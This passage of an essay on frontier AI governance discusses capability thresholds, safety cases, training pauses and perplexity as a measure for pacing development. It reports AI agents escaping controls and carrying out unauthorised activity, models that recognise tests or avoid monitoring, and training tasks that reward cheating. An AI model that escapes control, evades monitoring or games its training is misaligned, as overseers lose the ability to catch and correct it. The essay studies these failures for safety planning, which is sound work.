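One response to uncertain measurements is to assume the worst slightly early. OpenAI had already been planning as though each new model could reach High. The disruption from overestimating can be acceptable, but it grows with the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Treating every model as Critical would bring this disruption to many models that turned out not to need such strong safeguards.

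### Safety cases

A capability threshold triggers safeguards but gives no reason to expect them to work. A safety case is meant to provide that reason. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Developers would therefore have to argue for safety earlier than deployment. The guidelines include cleaning up training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, attacking the test environments to find gaps, keeping records that an agent cannot alter, and using live monitoring that can pause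 a run automatically. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

A good safety case would serve part of the purpose of the omnipotence test, because writing one means listing the assumptions that keep people safe. Both misconfigured systems failed on an assumption that could have been listed and checked. A safety case may then keep an assumption that has evidence and a margin, as Coral's argument about passwords does.

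OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unprecedented complexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that fully implementing the proposals would be "miles ahead of where we are today", but did not know whether it would be enough.

### Whether updates come in time

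Defenders of limited robustness can reply that developers don't have to get the bound right for all time, because they can revise it as they learn more. OpenAI did so repeatedly in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

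OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October. These pauses are short relative to the pace of the underlying trend. At AISI's February rate, task length grows by only about 7 per cent in two weeks, so a developer who notices a problem promptly may still have time to fix it.

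But in most of these cases, OpenAI learned that a safeguard was inadequate because a model had already got past it. OpenAI tightened its network controls after the Hugging Face attack and banned live internet access after the September escape. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Everyone survived these failures, as Shah hoped would be the case with early ones. Yudkowsky objects that learning from failures stops working at the first one that nobody survives, and these incidents don't show how far away that is.

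People also need to see failures in order to update, and a model that recognises tests or avoids monitoring may not show any. Astra is more encouraging, because OpenAI recognised its Critical capability through testing rather than a disaster.

Companies must also be willing to stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

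### Choosing the limit instead of predicting it

If nobody can predict how strong AI will become, developers might instead agree on how strong to make it. OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as people get better at controlling AI. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first requirement would focus on how well people can monitor the models.

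Such an agreement needs a common measure of strength. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

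Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. A model whose loss falls from 1.60 to 1.55 has removed only 8 per cent of its avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 1.00, but half if it is 1.50. Pachocki expects small improvements near that minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a limit that looks cautious on this scale may allow a large jump in ability.

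Perplexity also misses gains from training a model to reason, which greatly increases what it can do without improving its prediction of text. OpenAI would therefore use other evaluations alongside it. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra unfit for release, but hopes to build future models by giving the same base model more reinforcement learning. Those models would all have the same base-model perplexity as GPT-6.1 Astra, so that measure alone could not distinguish them.
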